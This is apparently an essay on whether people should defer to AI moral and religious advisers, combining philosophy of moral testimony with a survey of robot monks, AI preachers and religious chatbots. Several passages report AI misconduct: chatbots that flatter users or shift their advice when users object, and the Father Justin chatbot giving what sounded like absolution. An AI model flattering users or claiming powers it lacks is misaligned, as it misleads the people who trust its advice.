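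Hills concedes a good deal of this. She compares moral judgment to drinking. Someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not try to copy a temperate person who does. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow instructions. Hills and her critics could therefore agree that Peter should defer, but they disagree about whether he falls short of an ideal when he does. That question matters more when deferring is a habit than when it is a single decision. Asking once about wedding money does little harm, but someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel may never develop the abilities Hills describes.

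### The difficulty of checking a moral expert

The couple in Sliwa's example trust their friend's judgment, presumably because they have seen her use it well before. It is harder to say what would justify the same trust in a stranger or a machine. McGrath points out that anyone can test a weather app by going outside, and can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes last. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree about ethics, we have to use our own moral judgment to decide who is right. So although someone who always gets lost can still identify a good navigator, people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes.

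McGrath thinks this is a difference of degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that it is unjust. She also suggests looking at past disagreements. If I have usually come to agree with you after further thought, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree.

Judging a moral adviser by its past record is less reliable when the adviser is a chatbot. Users may come to agree with it because its arguments are fluent and long, or seldom disagree with it because it flatters them. Its maker can also replace the underlying model, so a good record from last year may not apply to the current one.

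Credentials are not enough to show that a moral adviser deserves deference. Singer's criteria for a moral expert include sound reasoning, knowledge of ethical theories, a grasp of the relevant facts and time to think. Current language models do well on most of these. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate would also qualify, and that professors who meet every criterion still contradict each other. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. If so, a utilitarian and a Kantian might disagree about which AI systems qualify.

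An adviser's conduct is also weak evidence of whether their moral advice is right. Pierson and Gibert mention research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but did not give more. McGrath compares such ethicists to doctors who smoke, whose medical knowledge we still trust. A preacher's fasting or celibacy doesn't show that he is right either, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

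*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious: it looks like deferring to someone no more competent than oneself. It would be just as odd for a mathematician to take an equally good mathematician's word for a proof. If that explanation is right, deferring to a machine with better moral judgment would not be odd, but users would still need some way of knowing that its judgment was better.

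### Raz's test and a scripture chatbot

In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's answer as two conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate only if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Raz allowed that other moral considerations might also count.

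Suppose a Protestant lent his brother $4,000 and his brother has repaid none of it. He asks a scripture chatbot whether he must forgive the debt, and it quotes the Lord's Prayer and tells him to write the money off. The reasons that already apply to him include what his faith teaches about debt, his brother's circumstances and the needs of his own children.

The chatbot can probably answer questions about the Bible better than the lender can, including questions about the passages that criticize borrowers who do not repay, but its only information about his brother is what he typed. Suppose he has 20 questions, ten about biblical teaching on money and ten about how to treat particular relatives. On his own, he would get 5 of the biblical questions and 7 of the family questions right, a total of 12. The chatbot would get 9 and 5, a total of 14. He would do better by following the chatbot on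 everything than by judging alone, but he would do best, with 16, by following it on the Bible and trusting his own judgment about his family.

The independence condition may rule out deference even where the chatbot is more accurate. Placani gives the example of a yacht club that bans inflatable toys from its marina. A member who does not care about such toys can easily leave that rule to the club's board. A believer who asks the date of a fast is in a similar position. Forgiving a brother is different, since many Christians think that forgiveness has to come from the heart. If they are right, the lender should decide for himself whether to forgive.

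In Raz's account, a directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. If the lender accepts the chatbot's account of biblical teaching, he should not count the Lord's Prayer as an additional reason to forgive the debt. But he never told the chatbot that he needs the money for his daughter's school fees, so its answer gives him no reason to ignore them. Raz also thought authorities should act mainly on reasons that apply to the people they direct, and a chatbot that changes its advice merely because the user objects is not doing that.

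People must also be able to tell that an authority meets the conditions, and Placani doubts that they often can. They may not know whether following it has improved their decisions, or how to weigh better decisions against the value of making their own. The lender may never learn whether he should have forgiven the debt, so he could not collect real figures like the invented ones.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test supplies the wrong kind of reason for authority. He ties authority to the standing to hold someone accountable, and good results alone do not give anyone that standing. A chatbot could therefore pass Raz's test without having any right to be obeyed. But the lender only wants to know whether following the chatbot's advice is wise, and the test still helps with that.

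The lender need not treat the chatbot's answer as final. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state that people can override is likely to work better than treating its laws as excluding other reasons. The lender could similarly accept the chatbot's biblical references by default and look up any that seem odd.

### Advisers that answer and assistants that question

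Some philosophers think a machine designed for the purpose could give better moral advice than most people. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software modelled on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike that judge, their adviser would take its moral principles from the user. A woman who wanted to reduce animal suffering without spending much more on food could tell it how much each aim mattered to her, and it could compare farms and prices far faster than she could.

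Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people often fail to live up to their own values because they are biased or lack information. An adviser that corrected these failings would increase users' autonomy, since users would choose the values and could reject the advice. It could also point out conflicts between a user's principles and her judgments about particular cases, helping her reach reflective equilibrium, in which the two fit together.

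This design avoids the need for a moral expert, and much of the help it offers is factual. But consistent values can still be bad. Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's *Moral Knowledge*, reports McGrath's example of someone who starts out convinced that we must occasionally kill at random. He could make all his beliefs fit together and still not be justified in holding them. An adviser that served a cruel man's values would help him be cruel more effectively. Its makers could refuse to accept such values, but they would then be making moral judgments for users.

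Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that users of such an adviser would do little moral thinking once they had entered their values. They propose an assistant that would question users, supply evidence, clarify concepts and point out faulty reasoning, but leave the verdict to them. It might ask the lender whether his brother can afford to repay, and whether he himself would expect forgiveness if he were in debt.

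In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. A Socratic assistant aims at propagation, but an adviser can achieve that while still giving its opinion. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A chatbot could give the lender its view and then help him test it.

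Questioning works best for people who have time and reasonably good judgment. Peter might answer every question carefully and still not recognize the sexism. Questions can also steer people. Asking an unhappy wife "Haven't you suffered enough?" pushes her towards leaving without giving a verdict that anyone could challenge.

Both proposals leave a problem about responsibility unsolved. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considers whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass the blame, or a demand for justification, to the speaker. If a pastor had told the lender to insist on repayment, the angry brother could ask the pastor to defend that advice. A chatbot could also produce a defence, but it might not match the basis of the original answer, and nobody would have to stand by it.

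Frequent advice may also leave people out of practice at moral judgment, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Sliwa thinks advice can instead build skill, since a junior doctor learns to read X-rays partly by asking a supervisor about difficult ones. The doctor probably learns more by attempting a reading first. A chatbot that answers before its user has formed an opinion removes that step, though only experiments can show how much learning people lose.

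### Obedience and argument in religion

Many religious traditions do not expect mature believers to settle every moral question for themselves. Benedictine monks, for example, promise obedience to an abbot. In *The Rule of St. Benedict and Modern Liberal Authority*, Zagzebski argues that authority under this sixth-century monastic rule satisfies Raz's principles. A monk who wants to grow closer to God and believes obedience will help has his own reasons to obey. She thinks Benedictine authority differs from modern liberal authority in the beliefs that lead people to seek it and in how far they trust it.

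For such a monk, deciding for himself may have little value, because giving up his own will is part of what he came to learn. A chatbot probably could not teach him this, because a user who gets an unwelcome answer can reword the question until he likes the reply, while a monk cannot easily escape his abbot.

The monastery also has protections that a chatbot lacks. A novice hears the whole Rule read three times over a year before he promises obedience. A monk who thinks a task is beyond him may tell the abbot why. The abbot should consult the community on important matters and expects to answer to God for his monks. These protections don't guarantee good treatment, and Cottingham (2014), in *Authority and Trust*, mentions frequent reports of abused trust in religious and other authorities. But he also takes seriously Zagzebski's argument that complete self-reliance is an incoherent ideal.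 Even a believer who reads the Bible alone usually depends on translators.

Zagzebski has also extended Raz's principles from action to belief, and uses them to defend moral and religious authority. *Epistemic Authority*, a critique of her argument, objects that accepting someone's descriptions does not automatically commit us to obeying their instructions. This objection applies especially to scripture chatbots. A chatbot that reliably reports what Paul wrote may earn users' trust as a reference work, and they may then also trust its advice about their children.

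Other religious teachings give argument a larger place. In a Talmudic story, the majority outvotes Rabbi Eliezer on a point of law, and a voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. On that view, scholars would have to reason together even if they had an infallible oracle. In the Buddhist Kalama Sutta, the Buddha tells villagers not to accept a teaching merely because a monk is their teacher. Yet many Jews and Buddhists also defer to rabbis and monks on practical questions, so whether a believer defers too much depends partly on what the tradition asks of that person on that question.

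### A checklist for judging deference

These checks apply separately to each kind of question, and human advisers can fail them too. Poor reliability alone is enough to make deferring a mistake. Accountability matters more as the possible harm grows, and the effect on a person's own judgment matters more when deferring becomes a habit.

| Check | What to ask | The lender and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
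| Reliability | Would following the adviser serve the person's own reasons better than judging alone? | Probably, on what the Bible says about debt; doubtful on how to treat his brother |
| Ability to check | Can the person compare the advice with a source, a result or an independent opinion? | He can look up the passages and ask his pastor, but events may never show whether the verdict was right |
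| Accountability | Will someone explain the advice and answer for any harm? | A pastor could; the chatbot's maker may accept no responsibility |
| Effect on the person's own judgment | Could the person explain the decision and handle a similar case without help? | He should be able to say why he forgave the debt and what he would do if a friend failed to repay him |

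## What happened when robots and chatbots were given religious roles

Whoever deploys a robot preacher or religious chatbot decides how to present it. Churches, temples and companies have presented these machines as art installations, study tools, festival guests and, in one case that went badly, a Catholic priest. These deployments show how believers treat a machine in a cleric's role outside the laboratory, but many lasted only days or months, and journalists followed them more closely than researchers did.

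A clockwork monk from the sixteenth century, now in a Smithsonian museum, beats its chest and moves its mouth as though praying. Modern religious robots are few. Smithsonian magazine's *Meet 'Gabi,' the Robot That Just Became a Monk* cites a 2024 literature review that found nearly a dozen robots taking part in liturgy and ritual, fewer teaching religion or giving spiritual care, and fewer still preaching. Believers' reactions were neutral to positive overall, but some people rejected the robots on doctrinal grounds, for instance because a robot cannot weep or worship.

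### Robots that talk, chant and bless

Xian'er, a robot monk at Longquan Temple in Beijing, became known abroad in 2016 through a New York Times report. The Pluralism Project's *A Robot Monk Captivates China, Mixing Spirituality With Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes it as two feet tall and "dispensing wisdom about religion and life". According to a Bowdoin College course page on science fiction, it could hold a simple conversation and perform seven types of motion on its wheels. Cheong saw the staff rephrase questions for the robot, and visitors who saw this had little reason to mistake it for an independent authority.

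In Japan, the company Nissei Eco dressed Pepper, a mass-produced humanoid robot, in silk monastic robes and had it chant the Heart Sutra while striking an instrument in time. The role is a serious one because Japanese memorial services help the dead mature into ancestors, according to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. In 2017, the year Pepper made headlines, an Indian firm introduced a robotic arm that waves the flames in the Hindu ceremony of aarti. Both tasks suit a machine if correct performance matters more than what the performer believes. Martien Halvorson-Taylor, a religious studies scholar quoted in Smithsonian magazine, connects robots to a very old argument about whether belief or practice matters more.

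A blessing is a harder case, since Christians disagree about how much it depends on the person who gives it. In 2017 the Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau brought a blessing robot, BlessU-2, to Wittenberg for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation. A visitor used a touchscreen to choose a language, a voice and a type of blessing, such as encouragement or renewal. The robot raised its arms, lit up its palms, read the blessing aloud and offered a printed copy. Nord, Ess and colleagues describe it in *Robotics in Christian Religious Practice* as basically a recycled cash machine run by simple algorithms. The church presented it as an art installation, and bystanders could watch each blessing.

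More than 10,000 people had some contact with the robot, and 1,923 of them wrote comments in a guestbook. The researchers classed 51 percent of the comments as positive, 29 percent as neutral and 20 percent as negative. One visitor called the robot an original idea and said they felt "genuinely" blessed. Another saw blessing by app as one more possibility for loneliness.

These figures probably overstate how many people accepted a blessing from a machine. A visitor could admire the idea without feeling blessed, and one of the "neutral" comments rejected the idea, saying that a personal blessing can only happen through a human being. Fewer than a fifth of the visitors wrote anything. Nord and colleagues conclude more modestly that the robot prompted people to work out what they thought a blessing requires. In a follow-up study, changing the robot's appearance, behaviour and functions made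 almost no difference to people's ratings, although they expressed strong preferences in interviews.

SanTO is a small robot that offers prayers and imitates a Catholic saint rather than a priest. *What about spiritual needs?*, an overview of robots in spiritual care, groups it with DarumaTO, a robotic version of a Japanese Zen doll that the engineer Gabriele Trovato developed to keep lonely older people company. The doll's sacred shape is meant to make it more appealing and perhaps encourage people to talk about spiritual matters. SanTO's design avoids some of the problems of a robot priest, because Catholics already pray before statues and don't expect them to fast or hold religious office. Nord and colleagues call SanTO a prototype, so its reception cannot show how a parish would treat it over several years.

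### Two robots in Kyoto

The Kōdaiji temple unveiled Mindar on 23 February 2019 as a robot version of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. A bodhisattva is a being who seeks enlightenment for the sake of others. At its debut, Mindar gave a talk on the Heart Sutra. The temple hoped Mindar's plain explanations would make Buddhist teaching more accessible, Tricycle reports, and the chief steward, Tensho Goto, said he wanted visitors to "think about the essence of Buddhism".

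The android Mindar is easier to accept as Kannon than a monk would be, because the Lotus Sutra describes Kannon taking whatever form will best reach the listener. Its sermons are also recorded, so they cannot introduce doctrine the temple does not expect. *AI robot monk unveiled in Japan* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, describes Mindar as still delivering sermons seven years after its debut. The temple evidently thinks it worth keeping, even though visitors who had watched it were less likely to donate than those who had not.

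Buddharoid followed in February 2026, when Seiji Kumagai, a professor at Kyoto University, installed his latest Buddhist chatbot in a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot, which did not yet have a face, walked around in front of reporters at a Kyoto temple in a simple grey garment, with its gloved hands pressed together. When a young journalist confessed to worrying too much, it suggested calming the mind and letting go of the thought. Many monks and therapists would have given the same advice, so the exchange is little evidence of whether people would follow Buddharoid on a harder question.

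Unlike Mindar, which has a temple's backing, Buddharoid is backed by a university and two companies. The university expects that humanoids may assist with or perform some rituals as Japan's population shrinks, but says that ethical discussion must continue. The robot's main audience so far has been the press. A month after the unveiling, Kyoto University's *New Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot "Buddharoid" Unveiled by Professor Kumagai and Team* (2026) listed coverage from about 30 countries but named no temple that had used the robot.

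### Gabi's precepts

On 6 May 2026 the Jogye Order, South Korea's largest Buddhist order, held an initiation ceremony for another G1 in the courtyard of Jogyesa, its main temple in Seoul. The robot wore monastic robes and a helmet shaped like a shaved head. It pressed its palms together, and a voice from it pledged devotion to the Buddha and his teaching. Monks normally touch an initiate's arm with burning incense, but they gave the robot a festival sticker instead, then hung 108 prayer beads around its neck. They named it Gabi, from Siddhartha, the Buddha's personal name, and the Korean word for mercy.

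Buddhists who take part in this ceremony accept five precepts, which the order rewrote for the robot. The order consulted Gemini and ChatGPT when drafting the new precepts, according to The Korea Times' *Buddhist sect welcomes humanoid robot Gabi with precept ceremony*. The Asia Business Daily's *Humanoid G1 Receives the Buddhist Name "Gabi"* lists both the original precepts and the robot's.

| Traditional precept | Gabi's precept |
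|---|---|
| Do not kill | Respect life and do not harm it |
| Do not take what is not given | Do not damage other robots or objects |
| Do not engage in improper sexual conduct | Follow and respect humans, and do not talk back |
| Do not lie | Do not act or speak deceptively |
| Abstain from intoxicants | Save energy and do not overcharge |

The third precept matters most for moral authority because a robot that may not talk back to humans could not tell pupils they are wrong, as a teacher sometimes must. The order seems to have been thinking more about good behaviour than about teaching. Ven. Seong Won, its head of cultural affairs, called the precepts the minimum rules for robots living alongside people and hoped that manufacturers would train robots on them.

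The Next Web's *A $13,500 Unitree robot was 'ordained' at Seoul's Jogyesa Temple* argues that these rules were the serious part of a publicity stunt, because engineers can act on "do not overcharge" more easily than on an appeal to human dignity. However, Park (2026), in *Robot monk Gabi's 'electric alms' caught on camera*, found in the manufacturer's documents that the G1's battery already blocks overcharging automatically, which weakens the example. The other four precepts are much harder to implement.

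Reports disagree about whether the robot Gabi became a monk. Deseret News (2026) reports that the order introduced Gabi on Instagram as the first humanoid robot monk, while Miami Herald's *Robot novice monk receives Buddhist precepts in Seoul* (2026) calls it a novice. But The Asia Business Daily notes that the ceremony resembled the one for lay followers, and the Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor Global describes Gabi as a lay practitioner, not a monk. Khaosod English's *South Korean temple ordains humanoid robot monk* (2026) helps explain the disagreement, since it reports that both monks and ordinary Buddhists can receive precepts and that Gabi was also to serve as a symbolic "honorary" monk during the festive season. The order therefore received Gabi as a lay follower, though it dressed and advertised the robot as a monk.

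Gabi's replies were recordings of Hong Min-suk, a manager at the order, who had sent them to the manufacturer, and an operator controlled the robot's movements remotely, according to IBTimes UK's *Humanoid Robot Gabi Becomes South Korea's First 'Honourary Monk'*. The promise not to deceive was therefore a recording of Hong, who was not taking the vow himself. Officials later acknowledged the arrangement.

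Unitree had lent the robot for the event, and The Next Web reports that visitors who came to see it found it gone by the afternoon. But Park reports that ten days later, Gabi and three other robed robots walked about 2.9 kilometres in Seoul's lantern parade, then went into a tent to recharge. One spectator said they looked tired. Either Unitree had sent the robot back or another G1 had been given the name.

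The order had reasons to want publicity. According to The Next Web, the Buddhist share of South Korea's population fell from 22.8 percent in 2005 to 15.5 percent in 2015, and the order's yearly intake of trainee monks and nuns fell from 510 in 1993 to 151 in 2017. A Reuters video of Gabi's pledge got more than a million views on the first day. Sujung Kim, who studies East Asian Buddhism at Johns Hopkins University, called the robot "a unique marketing visibility strategy". Some people online found the ceremony dystopian, and others found it funny.

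Some critics think no ceremony could make a robot a monk. In *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith*, from the National University of Singapore (NUS), the historian Jack Chia objects that robots are not sentient. Others may think a valid rite is enough, as the idea of charisma of office implies. Gabi's ceremony cannot settle the matter because nobody had asked the robot for guidance beforehand, leaving nothing to compare with how people treated it afterwards.

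### A service by ChatGPT and a Jesus in the confessional

In June 2023, more than 300 people filled St Paul's church in Fürth, Bavaria, for a service that ChatGPT had largely written. Jonas Simmerlein, a theologian at the University of Vienna, arranged it for the Kirchentag, a large Protestant convention. Inquirer's *AI Church Service Held In Germany* reports that he told ChatGPT it was a preacher at the convention and asked what a service would look like. Four avatars, two young women and two young men, led worship from a screen. Popular Science's *AI 'pastor' leaves churchgoers surprised but uninspired* reports that the service lasted 40 minutes and included music, prayers and a sermon.

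Mind Matters' *AI Plays the Reverend* (2023) quotes one of the worshippers, Heiderose Schmidt, who complained that "there was no heart and no soul." She also said the avatars spoke so fast and monotonously that she struggled to concentrate. Only the second objection has a technical fix. If a human had read the same script slowly and warmly, she might have been satisfied, or she might still have found the words themselves lacking.

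*Sacred Meets Synthetic* (Simmerlein, 2024) surveyed people who attended an AI service. Most responses were sceptical, though some participants reported spiritual experiences. Their main worries were technical limits, the replacement of humans, theological bias in the language model, and the AI's lack of personality and emotion. Younger people found the service more attractive, while older people found it more stimulating. The scepticism is more telling because the respondents had chosen to attend, and people who disliked the idea could have stayed away. Simmerlein thought that an AI could not know a congregation or bury its dead. The survey covered only one experimental service.

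The next year, St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, went further by putting an avatar of Jesus in a confessional. It built the installation, "Deus in Machina", with a research lab at Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts. Visitors asked questions, and a language model supplied with biblical texts generated the replies. The university says the project examined how far people can confide existential questions to a machine and accept its answers.

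The organizers had chosen the booth because it felt intimate. According to heise online's *Art experiment*, they asked visitors not to disclose private information and said expressly that a conversation with the avatar was no substitute for confession. Some newspapers missed this distinction. HSLU's *Deus in machina* lists a Daily Mail article whose headline said that the church was using an AI Jesus "to take confession".

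Over two months the installation recorded about 900 conversations, some with repeat visitors. Jesus.ch reports that about 200 were in English and that most visitors were Catholics over 40, although Muslims and Buddhists also came. ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine* says that visitors often left moved or deep in thought. Of the 290 people who completed a questionnaire, 60 percent (about 174 people, or roughly one for every five conversations) said they felt religiously or spiritually stimulated, which does not necessarily mean they believed what they heard.

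Marco Schmid, the theologian in charge, thought the avatar fired off answers without pausing. But he told stol.it, a news site in northern Italy, that its balance and empathy had impressed some sceptical theologians, who wondered whether they might have been better pastors if they had talked that way. The chapel switched the machine off on 20 October 2024, after a discussion with visitors and a last conversation with the avatar about death.

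A company in Southern California sells video calls with an AI Jesus that blinks slowly and pauses before it answers. KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* reports that 45 minutes a month costs $49.99. The makers say they trained the model on the King James Bible and on sermons, but they have not named the preachers. Customers therefore cannot find out whose theology they are paying for, although visitors in Lucerne could ask the chapel.

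### The AI priest who lost his title

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organization that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched Father Justin, a chatbot with a 3D character who looked and spoke like a priest and answered questions about the faith. America Magazine reports that in at least one conversation, a user confessed sins and the chatbot replied with what sounded like absolution. Catholics believe that only a priest can give absolution, so a user who thought the reply was valid might have skipped a real confession.

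Critics objected to presenting an AI as a priest, and Catholic Answers quickly dropped the title "Father". It admitted that it had not expected people to ask a chatbot for absolution, though perhaps it should have, since it had given the character a priest's name and appearance. The setting in Lucerne also encouraged confession, but the organizers had anticipated the problem and told visitors what the machine could not do.

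Father Justin's failure is also evidence that at least one user was willing to treat the chatbot as a priest, or to test whether it would act like one. The people behind the backlash objected to the chatbot's role but may not have used it themselves, so some users can defer to a chatbot in private even while officials resist it.

### Islamic chatbots and automated rulings

Islam has no single clerical hierarchy that could take away a chatbot's title, and Islamic AI products vary widely. Ahmad classifies them by who runs them, which subjects they cover, which branch of Islam they follow, how they find answers, and whether they offer education or something closer to a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law. QuranGPT is limited to the Quran, while WisQu draws on Shia law. Ask AiDeen gives fatwa-style guidance inside Muslim Pro, a widely used app.

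Governments and religious authorities run some of the most cautious services, choosing either the answers or the people who give them. Dubai's department of Islamic affairs launched Virtual Ifta, which answered a fixed set of common questions by chat. The UAE Fatwa Council's chatbot relies on a fixed, authoritative collection of texts. In 2017 Al-Azhar, a centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, set up kiosks where people could put questions to its staff.

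Commercial services often give users less information about their sources. Two of the 17 tools in Ahmad's comparison give none. This matters because authority in Islamic scholarship traditionally rests on legal method, consensus and chains of transmission, which show who passed a teaching to whom. A scholar can explain that a saying of the Prophet is poorly attested, or that the schools of law disagree about it. A chatbot may present an invented saying, a poorly attested one and a respected minority opinion with equal confidence, and a user without training will find it hard to tell them apart.

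Ahmad worries that personalization could make this worse by giving users answers that suit their existing beliefs. His survey compares products, not users, so it can show which products encourage people to treat them as authorities but not how many people do, and the "algorithmic religious authority" he describes still has to be measured. He also thinks Islamic chatbots may end up assisting scholars instead of displacing them.

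### Copies of living teachers

Some clergy have begun to build AI advisers themselves. Justin Lester, pastor of Friendship Missionary Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, made an AI version of himself to advise his congregation when he is unavailable. He gave it his books, his social media posts and every sermon he had ever preached, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. The authority of an AI like this comes from a person the user may know well. A church member who doubts its advice can ask Lester in person, a check that few religious chatbots have. But she may also assume that he has approved answers he has never seen.

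A computer science project at the University of Texas offers a partial remedy. Researchers trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, and invited him to test it. He told America Magazine that it performed very well and could point to the video and moment where he had said something. That lets users distinguish his teaching from the system's guesses. Sarvapriyananda still hesitates over AI gurus because a guru is supposed to have lived the teaching, which resembles Henrich's account of why sacrifice persuades.

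Other gurus are less hesitant. Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app with an AI feature that answers from a database of his teachings, and the self-help author Deepak Chopra offers "Digital Deepak". Shaykh AI draws on the approved teachings of Nurjan Mirahmadi, a Sufi teacher in Vancouver. When a journalist asked Shaykh AI what it was, its reply included the disclaimer "I am not a human being or a spiritual authority myself". This is accurate, but a user seeking Mirahmadi's guidance may still treat the chatbot's answers as having his authority.

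GitaGPT offers avatars of the god Krishna, who speaks in the Bhagavad Gita, rather than of a living teacher. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, calls it an "AI spiritual companion" and says he receives hundreds of messages about how helpful it is. In ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press report, he says he trusts the platform because it is based on the word of God, and asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" This reasoning is flawed because a language model writes the answers. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University, makes the related point that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it.

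The same report describes a family that turned to chatbots after a human guru had failed them. After Kripa Vaidyanathan's niece died in a car crash in 2024, a well-known guru told the grieving mother that it was the work of karma and that she should use the opportunity to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan found this cruel. She said it was easier to find peace of mind with ChatGPT because it did not judge them. The family later found a compassionate guru, whose time is limited, so AI remains useful between meetings. One family cannot show how common this is. But Vaidyanathan praised the chatbot's availability and gentleness, which people can value without granting it much moral authority.

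### Clergy who do not exist

The largest audiences belong to characters whose followers may not know the characters are artificial. Yang Mun, who has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers, appears as an elderly monk in a saffron robe and gives advice on forgiveness, relationships and anxiety. America Magazine reports that he is entirely AI-generated, but his website describes him as a teacher of traditional Eastern wisdom and sells books and a healing programme. Saahera Ashraf, a 32-year-old in Toronto, had saved some of his posts, believing he was an old man sharing what he had learned.

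Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, searched the account and found no statement that the monk was artificial. She found a video that advised people with back and hip pain to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days. She objects to using the robe, and the trust people place in monks, to sell products.

Rabbi Goldman, an AI character with a long grey beard and a black hat, gained more than 1.5 million followers by promising to reveal what Jews know about money. His videos promoted a $9 guide to investing "like the Jews". The account has since been removed from Meta's platforms. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, called the character a deepfake for antisemitism, but he does not object to an AI that teaches Judaism as long as users know what it is.

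Henrich's theory depends on displays of sacrifice being hard to fake. Neighbours can watch a monk for 40 years and see whether he lives simply. On Instagram, followers see only videos, and someone can use a generated face and robe to suggest the same 40 years of simple living with almost no effort. People like Ashraf thought they were trusting a real man, so Yang Mun's popularity is poor evidence that people accept moral guidance from machines. Follower counts are also a poor measure of deference, because people can follow an account with one tap and never act on its advice.

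### Which claims people accepted

| Case | Borrowed office or figure | Claimed identity | Ritual act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian'er | Monk | Robot monk | None; conversation | Drew visitors, with staff helping it to answer |
| BlessU-2 | Minister | Art installation | Gave blessings | About half of written comments were positive |
| SanTO | Saint | Robot in a saint's form | Offers prayers | Described as a prototype |
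| Mindar | Kannon | Android Kannon | Recorded sermon | Still preaching in 2026 |
| Buddharoid | Monk | AI robot from a university | None yet; prayer gesture | Shown to the press |
| Gabi | Monk | Lay follower and "honorary" monk | Received precepts | Joined the lantern parade |
| Fürth service | Preacher | AI experiment | Led worship | One service; mostly sceptical responses |
| Lucerne avatar | Jesus | Art experiment | None; expressly not confession | Ended as planned after two months |
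| Father Justin | Catholic priest | AI priest | Apparent absolution | Lost its title after criticism |
| UAE Fatwa Council chatbot | Mufti, a scholar who issues fatwas | Official automated service | None; answers on religious law | Part of a growing range of official services |
| Lester's double | The pastor himself | AI version of him | None; advice | Available to his congregation in 2026 |
| GitaGPT | Krishna | "AI spiritual companion" | None; advice | Founder reports many grateful messages |
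| Yang Mun | Buddhist monk | Human teacher | None; advice videos | More than 2.5 million followers |
| Rabbi Goldman | Orthodox rabbi | Human rabbi | None; videos about money | Removed from Meta's platforms |

Chatbots that speak as a sacred figure have caused less trouble than those that claim to be priests. Few visitors to the booth in Lucerne probably thought Jesus was inside, just as the audience at a passion play knows it is watching an actor. But a priest is a living person with recognized powers, and a chatbot called "Father" can leave a believer unsure whether her sins are forgiven.

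The machine's part in the ritual also matters. BlessU-2 gave blessings at a Protestant event, and Luther taught that all Christians share in the priesthood, so the robot was doing less that only clergy may do. In Seoul, monks performed the rite and the robot received it. Father Justin was the only machine that appeared to exercise a power its own tradition reserves for the ordained, and it was also the only one whose makers had to withdraw its clerical title.

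Fürth does not fit this pattern. Being honest about what a machine is can prevent a scandal but doesn't make a sermon moving, and most responses to the service were sceptical even though Simmerlein presented it openly as an experiment.

Machines that find and explain texts have met the least resistance. None of the religious leaders whom America Magazine interviewed rejected AI outright. Navon sees a use for it in navigating Jewish law, and Kushal Pereira, a pastor with a ministry based in Sri Lanka, uses it to find Bible verses. But Pereira thinks pastoring depends on relationships that grow through marriages, deaths and family crises. These leaders accept AI as an aid to their own work, which is easier for clergy to approve than AI that their congregations consult without them.

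The favourable reactions also come mainly from people who went to see something new, often after learning about it from press coverage. Visitors in Wittenberg and Lucerne gave their opinions on the spot, so neither study could record whether anyone later acted on what they heard from the machine. Lester's congregation would be a better place to study this, since its members can use his double every week and compare it with him.

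Yang Mun's account could provide a different test. If Instagram prominently labeled every video on the account as AI-generated, the share of followers who left would roughly measure how much his authority had depended on their belief that he was human.

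## Experiments comparing human and machine preachers

Researchers can test whether people discount a sermon because it comes from a machine by giving two groups the same sermon and changing only the preacher. Jackson and colleagues came closest to doing this in three studies published in 2023, which are still the main experimental evidence on machine preachers. They finished all three before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their machines delivered a fixed text or had supposedly written one, and none answered questions.

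### Mindar and the human preachers of Kōdaiji

For six weeks during the pandemic, two research assistants waited outside neighbouring buildings at Kōdaiji. In one building the robot Mindar gave its recorded sermon every half hour, and in the other a human preached. The assistants surveyed 422 people as they left. Jackson and colleagues excluded 24 who had come specifically to see Mindar, leaving 398 people, none of whom had heard both preachers.

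Every visitor rated both preachers on four statements: the preacher is a good religious role model, believes the message of the sermon, avoids harming others because of religious teaching, and treats people fairly for the same reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averaged 3.51 and Mindar 3.12. Visitors could then give the temple any part of the 1,000 yen (about $8) they were paid for taking part. Mindar's audience was less likely to give anything (68 percent did, compared with 80 percent of the human's audience), but the researchers found no clear difference in how many people gave the whole sum.

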